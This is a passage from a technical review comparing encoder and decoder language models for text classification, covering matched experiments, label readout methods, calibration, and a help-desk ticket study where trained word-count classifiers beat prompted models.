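| 17M | 79.5 | 77.6 | 1.9 | 77.7 |
| 32M | 83.4 | 80.4 | 3.0 | 80.9 |
| 68M | 87.0 | 83.9 | 3.1 | 83.9 |
| 150M | 89.2 | 85.6 | 3.6 | 85.8 |
| 400M | 91.3 | 88.2 | 3.1 | 87.6 |
| 1B | 91.8 | 89.9 | 1.9 | 89.0 |

The encoder is more accurate at every size. The 150M encoder scores a point higher than the 400M decoder, and the 400M encoder scores higher than the 1B decoder. At 400M, the decoder gets 11.8% of the pairs wrong and the encoder 8.7%, so the decoder makes about a third more errors.

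The recipe came from ModernBERT, a recent encoder, and might have favoured the encoders. However, the 1B Ettin decoder averaged 59.0 on ten general tasks commonly used to test decoders, against 56.6 for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, so the Ettin decoders are not weak for their size. A bigger limitation is that Weller and colleagues report results for the fine-tuned decoders on only one classification task, MNLI. They also tried 160 combinations of settings per model and published the best score, without reporting how much it varies between runs. The three-point leads are probably safe, since MNLI's test portion has nearly 10,000 pairs, but the 150M encoder's one-point win over the 400M decoder is less certain.

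The fine-tuning method can matter about as much as leads of this size. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained both models in the 400M Ettin pair to label chatbot prompts as safe or unsafe, using 29,095 labelled examples and up to 15 random seeds per set-up. They compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. When the models learned from the labels alone, full fine-tuning led by two to three points on both the encoder and the decoder. On the encoder, this gap closed once the team used the same search to choose the learning rates for both methods. They also used LoRA to train the decoder to write its label and then a one-sentence reason for it. This added 4.0 points and closed the gap with full fine-tuning, while a sentence of the same length with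 no content added nothing. Since the decoder writes the label before the reason, the reason can only have helped during training.

### Changing the objective while keeping the attention

The encoder's lead in Ettin could come from its attention, its training objective or both. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues partly separated the two by training 38 models of 210 million, 610 million and 1 billion parameters, some with the masked objective and some with the next-token objective, most of them on 100 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned all the models with bidirectional attention and classified each text from the average of its token vectors. Because every model then had access to the same words at every position, any difference in scores must come from pretraining.

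The study involved over 15,000 fine-tuning and evaluation runs, because the team repeated each one with six learning rates and five random seeds. These are the accuracies on the three classification tasks, with 40% of tokens masked in the masked models:

| Task | Objective | 210M | 610M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | masked | 90.4 | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| | next-token | 90.0 | 91.1 | 92.5 |
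| Whether two questions mean the same | masked | 85.5 | 87.0 | 87.4 |
| | next-token | 83.8 | 84.1 | 83.7 |
| MNLI | masked | 78.7 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| | next-token | 74.6 | 75.5 | 71.9 |

Averaged over the three tasks, masked training leads by 2.1, 3.4 and 5.5 points as model size increases. The lead comes from the two tasks that require comparing one sentence with another, while the objective makes almost no difference for sentiment. This fits the explanation based on attention, though three tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

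Most of the 12.5-point gap on MNLI at 1B probably comes from the disruption of switching the next-token models to bidirectional attention, which a researcher who fine-tuned a decoder in the normal way would avoid. These models first used bidirectional attention in fine-tuning, and trained with it for at most 1,000 steps, or 32,000 examples. The switch is also the likely reason that the 1B next-token model did worse on MNLI than the 610M one, since larger models normally do better. In Ettin, the decoder trails the encoder by only 1.9 points at the same size and on the same task.

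Next-token training was nevertheless faster at the start. After 5,000 steps, or about 12 billion tokens, the 610M next-token model averaged 78.6 on classification and the masked model 72.5. By 10,000 steps the masked model had caught up, and by 40,000 it led by almost three points. This suggested starting with next-token training and finishing with masked training. With 42,000 steps in total, 10,000 next-token steps followed by 32,000 masked steps averaged 87.9, against 87.0 for masked training alone and 83.6 for next-token training alone. The combination also scored highest at the two shorter training budgets tested, by 0.6 and 0.3 points. These gains are small but required no extra training steps.

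### Can further training turn a decoder into an encoder?

If next-token training is a good start for an encoder, then the many large decoders that companies have already released might become very good encoders. LLM2Vec (BehnamGhader et al., 2024) converts a trained decoder by removing its causal mask, which makes attention bidirectional, and continuing training on texts with blanks. The model predicts each blank from the vector at the position before it, because a decoder has already learned to predict the next token from that position. Researchers can then fine-tune the model like any other encoder.

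Two studies tested conversions of this kind with nearly the same amount of extra training and got opposite results. Weller and colleagues trained most of their Ettin decoders on another 50 billion tokens. This changed MNLI accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.5 points, leaving the converted decoders well behind the encoders, although it did improve document search at every model size. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues gave a 610M decoder about 52 billion tokens of masked training, and gave the same amount to an encoder already trained on 100 billion. The converted decoder scored higher on classification, 88.4 to 87.5.

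Weller and colleagues attribute the difference to the length of the original pretraining, which was 100 billion tokens in the other study and about 2 trillion in most of theirs. Next-token training learns faster, which gives a decoder a head start that still helps after 100 billion tokens but no longer matters with much more data.

This explanation is plausible, but a later study gives a reason to distrust results from short pretraining. In *UltraBERT*, Park, Lee and Kang (2026) trained encoders on up to 8.8 trillion tokens and retested what share of the words to mask. Earlier work with 10 to 100 billion tokens, including by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, had found that larger models do better with more masking. With trillions of tokens, Park and colleagues found that less masking was better for classification at every model size. The conclusion about conversion could also fail to hold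 with longer pretraining.

But the studies also differ in how long the conversion was relative to pretraining. Fifty billion tokens is 2.5% of Ettin's pretraining, while 52 billion is more than half of the other study's. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried shorter conversions, their decoder was still 1.7 points behind the encoder after about 5 billion tokens, or 5% of pretraining, and caught up only at around 28 billion. Perhaps a decoder pretrained on 2 trillion tokens could also catch up, given several hundred billion tokens of masked training instead of 50 billion. Neither team tested this. Weller and colleagues chose the small share because people who convert a released model can rarely afford more.

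Ettin also tests the reverse conversion, in which finished encoders are trained on next-token prediction for another 50 billion tokens. These models lost 0.7 to 2.4 points on MNLI but still beat the original decoders at every size, by 0.6 to 2.2 points. At least some of the benefit of masked pretraining therefore survives the further training.

Newer evidence supports putting next-token training before masked training, even in a model that has already been trained at length. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) adapted ModernBERT to biomedical text. Switching temporarily to next-token training and then back to masked training improved results more than masked training alone, with the same data and computing time. The gain was 0.3 to 0.8 points on English tasks and 1.2 to 2.8 on French ones. Because they started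 from an encoder, the result does not settle whether a decoder can catch up.

The dispute has little practical effect for very large models, because few large encoders exist. Weller and colleagues expect that an encoder of 3 billion parameters would beat the converted decoders of 7 billion or more that top the rankings for text representation. Until someone trains such encoders, they too think that converted decoders are likely to be the best option at that scale. Their forecast also assumes that the encoder's lead persists with more training, which the work of Park and colleagues calls into question. The encoders that Park and colleagues trained stopped improving on classification after 1 to 2 trillion tokens, while decoders continue to improve beyond that. Ettin's encoders may therefore have been close to their ceiling after 2 trillion tokens, while its decoders still had room to improve.

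### When the fine-tuned decoder is bigger or newer

Outside matched experiments, fine-tuned decoders often do better than encoders. For a 2025 competition in classifying discourse relations, Ju, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned one model of each type on corpora in 16 languages (*DeDisCo at the DISRPT 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). The models had to choose among 17 labels, deciding, for instance, that "so the council closed the school" gives the result of "the roads flooded". The decoder was more accurate on 34 of 38 corpora and averaged 71.3, against 64.3 for the encoder. On a Polish corpus it led by 19 points.

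The two models were not closely matched. The decoder was Qwen3-4B from 2025 with one layer removed. The encoder was one half of mT5-XL, a 3.7-billion-parameter encoder-decoder model from 2021. The decoder also received long written instructions, which added one to two points over a terse format, and the sentences around each pair, which added about three points on most corpora. Extra context often lowered the encoder's scores. The decoder's seven-point lead could easily come from four years of progress in pretraining and better inputs, rather than from causal attention. The result does show that causal attention is no serious obstacle, even on a task that depends on how two pieces of text relate.

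Bolaños, Salatino and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling and Classifying the Components of a Literature Review*, fine-tuned 25 models to label sentences from scientific papers by their function, such as reporting a result or pointing out a research gap. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Fine-tuned model | Type | Parameters | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | decoder | undisclosed | 96.4 |
| SuperNova-Medius | decoder | 14B | 94.3 |
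| Nemotron-8B | decoder | 8B | 93.6 |
| Gemma2-2B | decoder | 2B | 92.8 |
| SciBERT | encoder | 110M | 92.8 |
| BERT | encoder | 110M | 86.1 |
| Llama3.2-3B | decoder | 3B | 85.7 |

Decoders take the top places, but the test set has only 140 sentences, so each sentence is worth 0.7 points. GPT-4o-mini made five errors and SciBERT about ten. SuperNova-Medius classified only about two more sentences correctly than SciBERT, which has less than a hundredth of its parameters. Bolaños and colleagues also reported the best of four training set-ups for each open decoder but the best of two for each encoder, which gave the open decoders more chances to score well by chance.

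SciBERT scores 6.7 points higher than BERT, a larger difference than either of these leads. The two encoders have the same design and size, but SciBERT learned from scientific papers. On this task, the choice of pretraining text mattered more than the choice between SciBERT and the best decoder.

The largest decoder in this group of studies is Qwen3.8-27B. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) trained it with LoRA on 500 labels per task, trained encoders (mostly RoBERTa-large or DeBERTa-v3-large) on the same labels, and compared both with Jev, the commercial decision model. With optimised questions, Jev was equivalent to the encoders to within two points, excluding one task where encoder training was unstable. The tuned Qwen model was 3.7 points more accurate than Jev, which puts it roughly two to six points ahead of the encoders. However, it has more than 60 times as many parameters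 as they do, and its result comes from a single training run. Training it took about an hour per task on one H100 data-centre graphics processor and needed 56 GiB of memory.

### Points from architecture and points from training

In 2023, the best zero-shot model trailed the fine-tuned encoder by 10 to 40 points on several tasks, and the gap on empathy was still 40 points in 2026. In the matched experiments, architecture contributed about two to five points. Even the 12.5-point difference on MNLI, which is probably an overestimate of architecture's effect, would explain only the smallest of those gaps.

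The chat models' size makes architecture an even less likely explanation. In Ettin, the 1B decoder scores 89.9 on MNLI and the 150M encoder 89.2, so a decoder about seven times the encoder's size can match it, even with a third of the pretraining data. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion parameters, nearly 500 times as many as RoBERTa-large. If causal attention and next-token training were its only disadvantages, it should have scored higher than RoBERTa-large. This is a long extrapolation, because the matched pairs only go up to 1 billion parameters, but the results from larger fine-tuned decoders are consistent with it.

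Bolaños and colleagues also ran 12 decoders zero-shot on the same 140 sentences, so their results allow a comparison of fine-tuned and zero-shot models among decoders alone. The best zero-shot model, Claude Sonnet, reached an F1 of 82.6, and GPT-4 reached 76.8. In their best set-up, all 17 fine-tuned decoders beat both, including models with only 1 to 3 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 490 labelled sentences, GPT-4o-mini, a small relative of GPT-4, scored almost 20 points higher than zero-shot GPT-4.

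## How a label is read out of a generative model

A zero-shot model can also lose points in the readout, the step that turns its output into one of the codebook's labels. In the September 2026 tests by Ibrahim and Zaki, some models lost most of their score on one task because of readout failures. A stricter readout changed the median score for Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the strongest models, by less than a point.

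### Three ways to get a label

Take the tweet "Cut taxes, not nurses" again, with the labels "favour", "against" and "neither".

The oldest method compares label-word probabilities, and the model writes nothing at all. A program computes how probable each label is as a continuation of the prompt and picks the highest. If a label *y* consists of several tokens, its probability is a product:

P(*y* | *x*) = Πⱼ P(*y*ⱼ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ⱼ₋₁)

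A label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each below one, so long labels tend to score lower than short ones. Researchers often correct for this by averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens. Or they list the labels in the prompt as A, B and C and compare only the probabilities of those letters, which takes a single pass through the model.

The second method lets the model write its answer and then searches the text for a label. It works with any chat model, but the answer may be a refusal, a paraphrase, or a paragraph that mentions two labels.

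The third method is constrained output. At each step, the software sets to zero the probability of every token that cannot continue a permitted label, then selects the next token from the rest. Researchers usually request this by sending a schema, a machine-readable template that lists the permitted labels.

The model's provider often determines which method is possible. None of the 19 language models that Ibrahim and Zaki accessed over the internet returned usable token probabilities. ChatGPT returned some when Thelwall and Yang (2025) used it to score 96,800 journal articles in April 2025 (*Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*), but only for the five most probable tokens at each position, which is too few for a codebook with 21 topics. Thelwall and Yang also warn that the first token may begin a preliminary comment instead of the answer.

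### Synonyms divide the probability of one meaning

Comparing the probabilities of label words can pick the wrong label even when the model favors a correct answer. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) give the example of a man who wants to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", a good answer that isn't among the options. This leaves little for "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" can score higher. The paper calls this effect surface-form competition because different strings with the same meaning compete for a fixed amount of probability.

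The same can happen with the tweet. In this invented example, the model has mostly understood it:

| Continuation | Probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "supports" | 0.30 | favour |
| "favour" | 0.12 | favour |
| "pro" | 0.08 | favour |
| "against" | 0.20 | against |
| "neither" | 0.10 | neither |
| anything else | 0.20 | none of these |

Half of the probability belongs to the right meaning. The readout compares only 0.12, 0.20 and 0.10, so it returns "against".

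*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the competition by subtracting each label's probability from the total probability of all strings with that label's meaning, then adding up the differences. Here the sum is 0.50 − 0.12 = 0.38. By the paper's test, synonyms cannot have changed the answer if the strings outside the label list have less total probability than the gap between the top two labels. In the example, the outside strings total 0.58 and the gap is 0.08, so synonyms could have changed the answer, and they did.

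Holtzman and colleagues divided each option's probability by its probability after a short generic phrase, such as "the answer is:". A rare string like "whirlpool bath" can then score well if the question makes it much more probable than usual. With the largest GPT-3, this raised accuracy from 63.6% to 71.4% on the sentiment of film reviews and from 33.2% to 58.0% on a set of science questions. But accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3% on an easier set of science questions, so dividing by the generic probability sometimes removes useful information.

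A simpler remedy is to list the labels in the prompt, which moves probability from the synonyms to the labels. The 2023 paper found that this does not always make the answers more accurate, so competition between synonyms cannot be the only cause of errors.

Constraining the output does not solve the problem. If each label is a single token and the model always picks the most probable token, masking the other tokens gives the same result as comparing label words. For the tweet, constrained output would return "against", a valid label with no sign of an error. If this happened often in current models, forcing the format should lower their scores, but in the one such test by Ibrahim and Zaki, described below, the median score rose slightly.

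### Preferences that exist before the model reads the text

A model may also favour a label regardless of the text. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) describes three such biases in GPT-3-era models. In common-token bias, the model favours words that are frequent in pretraining data, such as "United States" over "Saint Lucia". The other two arise when the prompt contains labelled examples, because models favour the label that most of the examples have and the labels that appear near the end of the prompt.

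The paper's remedy, contextual calibration, measures the bias by giving the model an input with no content, such as "N/A". In its simplest form, it divides each label's probability by the label's probability on that input and rescales the results to add up to one:

*q*(*y*) = [P(*y* | *x*) / P(*y* | "N/A")] / Σₖ [P(*k* | *x*) / P(*k* | "N/A")]

With two labels and invented numbers:

| | favour | against |
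|---|---|---|
| Probability for the tweet | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probability for "N/A" | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| First row divided by second | 1.33 | 0.86 |
| Corrected probability | 0.61 | 0.39 |

The uncorrected answer is "against". But the model gives "against" a probability of 0.70 even without a tweet, so the tweet has raised the probability of "favour", and the corrected answer is "favour". With two labels, the correction amounts to moving the threshold, here by lowering the probability above which the program answers "favour" from 0.50 to 0.30.

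The gains varied by task. In the comparison by Holtzman and colleagues, contextual calibration raised the largest GPT-3 from 63.6 to 75.8 on film reviews, a larger gain than their own method produced. On two tests of whether one sentence implies another, calibration added 1.8 points on one and nothing on the other.

One reason that correcting a model's label bias with "N/A" can fail is that "N/A" is not always free of content. *Batch Calibration* (2023) examined a task in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the two match word for word, so the model tends to predict that one follows from the other, and the correction introduces a bias of its own. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) replaces "N/A" with random words drawn from the researcher's own unlabelled texts and averages over several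 draws. *Batch Calibration* reports that this method also failed on the question task, and instead estimates the bias from a batch of real inputs.

The correction also assumes that the labels should be equally probable when the input has no content. If 1% of posts are hateful, a model's bias towards "not hateful" may be correct, and removing it would produce more false alarms.

Raw readouts still show these preferences. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), a paper on a decision model, cites a 2026 study in which a pretrained model's probabilities favoured some labels and some list positions on two tasks with 20 options. Researchers can apply the correction to open models they run themselves, but not to a commercial model that returns only text.

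### The order of the options

Listing the labels in the prompt can also bias the model's choice. A model might choose the option lettered A too often wherever it appears in the list, or the first option too often whatever its letter. According to the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), Zheng and colleagues traced the bias mainly to the letters. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites a study of 43 models in which a preference for "A" persisted when the order was random, and an earlier study in which reordering the options lowered performance by 13% to 75%.

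Newer models seem less sensitive to position, but they still show some bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tested recent models on multiple-choice knowledge questions. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt greatly reduced the bias in almost all of them. Labelled examples in the prompt increased the bias in some models, including DeepSeek V3.2, but had little effect on the larger DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.2.

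Social science categories are often less clear-cut than the answers to knowledge questions. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He and Brandt (2026) had open models read news text and identify what one political actor did to another, using detailed coding rules. When they reversed the order of the codebook's entries, 21.2% of the predictions on 312 examples changed, although every label and definition stayed the same. A changed prediction isn't necessarily a new error, since both labels may be wrong, but at most one can be right, so at least one order gave a wrong label on at least a fifth of the examples.

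Ibrahim and Zaki checked for position bias in their 2026 tests by comparing how often each model chose the first option with how often that option was correct. The first option was correct for about 29% of the texts, and the 19 language models chose it for 21 to 29%. This is weak evidence about position bias because the options always came in the same order, so a model that avoids the first option would look the same as one that misunderstands that category and uses it too rarely.

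For commercial models that return only text, *GYROval* describes reordering as the only workable remedy. The researcher runs each text several times with the labels in different orders and takes the most frequent answer, so using three rotations of a three-label list triples the cost. Training can also reduce sensitivity to label order. *Rigel-Ladon* cites a decision model that was trained on shuffled options and changed only 2.3 to 2.8% of its answers when the order changed. A fine-tuned encoder does not have this problem, because its labels are rows of a matrix and never appear in the input.

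### What unreadable answers cost in 2026

Across the 18 tasks, about 2% of the language models' answers in Ibrahim and Zaki's main test contained no readable label. Three quarters of these came from a single task, implicit hate, where a model must choose among six kinds of hateful message. A quarter of all answers there were unreadable, and the share differed enormously between models:

| Model | Unreadable answers, out of 498 | Macro-F1 |
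|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium | 368 | 17.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 281 | 26.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 266 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 231 | 33.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 57.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 54.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4 | 59.7 |

Ibrahim and Zaki say they excluded unreadable answers from all metrics, but their published accuracies fit only if those answers count as errors. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, labelled 279 of the 498 texts correctly, which gives its published accuracy of 56.0%. Counting only the 474 readable answers would give 58.9%.

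Mistral Medium therefore could not have scored above 26% accuracy on this task, even if every readable answer had been right. Its macro-F1 of 17.8 mostly measures how often the program found a label. Refusals are a likely cause of the missing labels, and may also have caused GPT-4's very low score on this task in 2023.

As a control, Ibrahim and Zaki ran Gemini 3.8 Flash again on all 18 tasks with a schema that listed the permitted answers. Median macro-F1 rose from 66.9 to 67.6. Unreadable answers fell only from 34 to 16, because some of the provider's replies reverted to ordinary text. On the emotion task, every answer was readable both times and the score still rose by 3.8 points, so the format can affect which label the model chooses as well as whether the answer is readable. The largest gain was 11.4 points, on the task with 114 film tropes.

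The control covers only one model, which had few unreadable answers, so a schema might still help Mistral Medium a lot on implicit hate. But the comparison with fine-tuned encoders uses the best model on each task. On implicit hate that was Claude Opus 5, which gave four unreadable answers. Unreadable answers therefore do not explain why the best zero-shot models of 2026 still do worse than encoders on some tasks.

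### Asking about each label separately

Generative models are not the only zero-shot classifiers. Aarab (2026), in *BTZSC*, compared 38 models on 22 English datasets covering topic, sentiment, emotion and intent, such as what a bank customer wants. Every model received the same description of each label, for example "The overall sentiment within the Amazon product review is positive". The families differ in how they match a text to these descriptions:

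- Entailment encoders have learned from pairs of sentences to judge whether one implies the other. They score whether the text implies each description.
- Embedding models turn the text and each description into vectors, and the closest description wins.
- Rerankers come from search engines, where they score how well a document matches a query. Here the text is the query and the descriptions are the documents.
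- Instruction-tuned language models see all the descriptions as lettered options. Aarab compares the probabilities of the letters.

| Family | Best model | Parameters | Mean macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoders without further training | BERT-large | 340M | 0.30 |
| Entailment encoders | DeBERTa-v3-large | 304M | 0.60 |
| Embedding models | GTE-large | 434M | 0.62 |
| Instruction-tuned language models | Mistral-Nemo | 12B | 0.67 |
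| Rerankers | Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 8B | 0.72 |

The winning reranker is itself a decoder-only model. Its prompt contains the text and one description, and asks whether they match. The program then compares the probabilities of two words:

P(match) = exp(*v*_yes) / (exp(*v*_yes) + exp(*v*_no))

where *v* is the score that the model gives each word before the softmax. The label with the highest probability of a match wins. This avoids both synonyms and list order, but it needs one pass per label, or 77 passes for each message in the banking dataset.

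Aarab also tested Qwen3-8B, an ordinary chat model of the same family and size, with lettered options. It averaged 0.66. Grouping the datasets by number of labels shows where the reranker's advantage lies:

| Mean macro-F1 | 2 to 6 labels (16 datasets) | 10 to 77 labels (6 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B, yes or no | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-8B, letters | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| GTE-large, vectors | 0.67 | 0.49 |

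With few labels, the two Qwen models score about the same. With many, the chat model scores 19 points below the reranker and also below an embedding model with about a twentieth of the chat model's parameters. The letter codes probably explain part of this gap, since 77 options need more codes than the alphabet has letters, and the model must link each code to a description far back in the prompt. But the reranker also had extra training in matching texts to descriptions, and Aarab's results can't show how much of the gap comes from each cause. The film-trope task, where the schema helped Gemini most, also had by far the most labels of the tasks in its test. A researcher with a long codebook should therefore test more than one readout.

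Aarab included only language models of up to 12 billion parameters because they are fast and cheap to run. The reranker led these models by five points, but larger ones such as Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash might well beat it.

### Models that return only a label

Decision models, such as TypeSafe's Jev, are built to score only the permitted options, all in one pass, so they cannot give an unreadable answer. Jev and the two small open models in the main test gave no unreadable answers in 23,703 calls. TypeSafe has not published how it trains Jev.

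*Koa-decision* (Dai, Pentyala and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a similar system at the software company Salesforce. The researchers extend a decoder's vocabulary with up to 500 new tokens that never occur in ordinary text, and assign one to each label. The prompt gives the token for each label, and the model answers with a single token. Ordinary labels can be longer: "book a flight" takes several tokens, and even the number 100 may take more than one. During training, the researchers shuffle the assignment from example to example, because without shuffling the model memorised the tokens and could not handle new sets of labels. On a private set of customer requests, the trained model was right 85.5% of the time, about as often as Claude Opus 4.8, and answered in about half a second.

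Training of this kind may matter less than the underlying model. Ibrahim and Zaki also tested open decision models that developers released within days of Jev. The highest median macro-F1 among them, 55.0, came from an ordinary Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and no extra training. Its developer compared the probabilities of the option letters. A specially trained model with 9 billion parameters scored 53.8, and Jev scored 59.4.

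### Can the stated confidence be trusted?

A researcher could save a lot of checking if a model's confidence showed which labels are likely to be wrong. The usual test is expected calibration error. The program groups the texts into bins by stated confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences, weighted by the number of texts:

ECE = Σ_b (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

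Suppose a model labels 60 texts with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and labels 40 texts with 60% confidence and gets 60% of them right. Its expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by the number of texts, is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

Ibrahim and Zaki used 15 bins of equal width. For Jev, they used the confidence it returns. They had the language models state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100 in their replies, a method with a poor reputation. Claude Opus 5 nevertheless had a median error of 0.066, against 0.157 for Jev, and two other Claude models did better than Jev. The other 16 language models did worse than Jev, with errors up to 0.33.

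Some of these differences depend on how the bins are drawn. Language models tend to give a few round numbers as their confidence, which can make their error look smaller when the bins have equal width. With bins that hold equal numbers of texts, Claude Sonnet 5's error doubles from 0.075 to 0.156, about the same as Jev's, while Opus 5's is still lower at 0.089. A small labelled set can also correct much of the overconfidence. Ibrahim and Zaki divided the log-odds of each model's stated confidence by a single number, which they fitted for that model on three pilot tasks. For Llama 4 Scout the number was 8.4, which turns a stated 90% into 56%, and the model's median error on the other tasks fell from 0.312 to 0.060.

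A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence is useless for finding mistakes. If a model is right 60% of the time and gives every label 60% confidence, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence is the same for correct and incorrect labels. Jev's confidence is fairly useful for finding mistakes. Ibrahim and Zaki kept Jev's label when its confidence was at least 80% and sent the remaining texts to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Median accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 67.8% for Gemini alone, and the cost was 56% of Gemini's.

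Token probabilities can also carry information that a single answer loses. Thelwall and Yang had ChatGPT 4o-mini rate articles from one to four stars. Weighting the possible ratings by their token probabilities gave scores that correlated slightly better with expert assessments of the authors' departments. Asking the model to state a percentage for each rating made the correlation substantially worse. ChatGPT 4o-mini is older and smaller than the Claude models whose stated confidence did well in 2026.

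Empathy is the clearest failure. Jev was at least 90% confident about 78% of the replies, but only 38% of those labels were right, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three equally common labels. It labelled 422 of the 498 replies as asking no questions about the person's situation, but only 166 belonged in that category. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same mistake, recognising 91% of the replies without questions but only 4% of those with specific ones. Jev was highly confident about a larger share of texts here than on any other task, so a researcher relying on confidence alone would have chosen empathy as the safest task to automate. Checking even 50 hand-labelled replies would have revealed the problem.

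## What labelled examples teach that a prompt does not, and why word counts can win

A model can return a valid label every time and still apply the wrong rule for choosing it. In a 2026 test on help-desk tickets, a classifier based on word counts put 85% of them in the right category, while the best of four prompted language models got 48% right. The word-count classifier had learned from 33,486 labelled tickets, whereas the prompted models were given the category names and at most 24 examples.

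### What a set of labels contains

Suppose a help desk sorts tickets into "Access" and "Purchase", and a new ticket reads "need visual studio license". By Bayes' rule, the probability that it belongs to category *k* is

P(*k* | text) = P(*k*) P(text | *k*) / Σⱼ P(*j*) P(text | *j*)

where P(*k*) is how common the category is and P(text | *k*) is how typical the text is of that category.

In an invented set of 3,000 labelled tickets, 2,400 are Access and 600 are Purchase. The word "license" occurs in 5% of the Access tickets (120) and 10% of the Purchase tickets (60). Two thirds of the tickets with this word are therefore Access tickets, so "Access" is the better guess. A classifier that assumed the two categories were equally common would choose "Purchase" at two-to-one odds, because the word occurs at twice the rate in Purchase tickets.

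A linear classifier on word counts learns from the labels which words indicate each category, through its coefficients, and how common each category is, through a constant for each one. It also learns how the annotators separated the categories. For example, this help desk might file requests for a license to software the company already owns under Access. Nobody could guess that rule from the two category names, but the labels follow it, so the classifier learns to associate "visual studio" with Access.

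A prompt can convey all of this too, if its author knows it and writes it down. But authors often don't know how common each category is until someone has labelled a sample, and few codebooks settle every borderline case. Where the prompt gives no guidance, the model relies on the concept of the category it learned in pretraining. That concept is usually good enough for "sports" or "joy", but it evidently was not for the empathy labels, on which every prompted model of 2026 scored below chance. The trained encoder did well on those labels, so the texts contain the necessary information, but the prompt did not convey how the annotators had told the categories apart.

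How closely a zero-shot model's predicted category frequencies match the actual ones depends on the task. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, averaged the probabilities that zero-shot models gave to each category and compared the averages with the actual shares. Their measure was half the sum of the absolute gaps, so 0.25 means that a quarter of the probability went to the wrong categories. The difference was at most 0.033 for every model on requests to a virtual assistant, but 0.23 to 0.27 on hate speech and 0.17 to 0.38 on the tone of financial news. Either a wrong estimate of the category frequencies or a misplaced boundary between categories could produce such a difference, and labelled examples correct both, but this measure can't distinguish them.

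### Eight categories of IT ticket

The help-desk test comes from Gupta (2026), *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*. The public dataset has 47,837 short requests from employees, in eight categories: Access, Administrative rights, HR Support, Hardware, Internal Project, Miscellaneous, Purchase and Storage. Gupta trained several classifiers on 70% of the requests and tested every system on the same 1,000 requests. The trained encoder was DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT.

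| Trained on 33,486 tickets | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.879 |
| TF-IDF with a linear support vector machine | 0.867 |
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 0.847 |

| Prompted | Category names only | With 24 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.360 | 0.477 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.376 | 0.459 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.355 | 0.447 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.378 | 0.255 |

The largest category holds 28% of the tickets, so always guessing it would beat Llama with examples and come within ten points of every model given only the category names. Llama's score with examples was low partly because 15% of its answers began with a polite preamble and reached the 64-token limit before giving a label. This problem doesn't explain the other models' scores.

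Logistic regression on word counts beat the best prompted model by 37 points, and DistilBERT beat logistic regression by another 3. Nearly all of DistilBERT's 40-point lead over the prompted model therefore comes from having the labels, and very little from using a language model. Adding three labelled tickets per category to the prompt raised the scores of Claude Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen by 8 to 12 points, which is further evidence that labels help.

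The errors show what the models could not learn from the category names. For seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt, the most common confusion was labelling another category's tickets "Miscellaneous". Llama put 72 Access tickets there, including one that reads "password hello please help passwords guest thank". A person would probably file a password problem under Access, but "Miscellaneous" is a defensible answer for a model without information about what this company puts there. Other errors came from single words. Qwen labelled 58 Hardware tickets as Access, including "weekend access and for the event". The ticket "visual studio professional license" is labelled Access in the dataset, but Llama labelled it Hardware.

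Word-count models can also score well by memorising, because help-desk tickets often follow templates. Gupta found that 7.1% of the test tickets had a near-duplicate in the training data. After he regrouped the tickets so that near-duplicates fell on the same side of the split, logistic regression's accuracy was almost unchanged, at 0.850.

The study's main limits are in how it tested prompting. All four language models are small or cheap, and two of them have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. None received category definitions, although names like "Internal Project" and "Administrative rights" are not self-explanatory. Gupta acknowledges this and names a prompt with definitions as an important missing control. A leading model given a page of definitions would surely score higher than 0.477, but how much higher is unknown. The 37 points therefore measure the disadvantage of prompting a cheap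 model with only category names, and shouldn't be read as the gap between prompting and training in general.

The trained model's confidence was also more useful. Gupta kept only the answers to which logistic regression gave a probability of at least 0.60 and left the other tickets for a person. The kept answers covered 70.5% of the full test set and were 95.0% accurate. GPT-4o-mini with examples stated 100% confidence for every ticket, so its confidence could not help identify errors.

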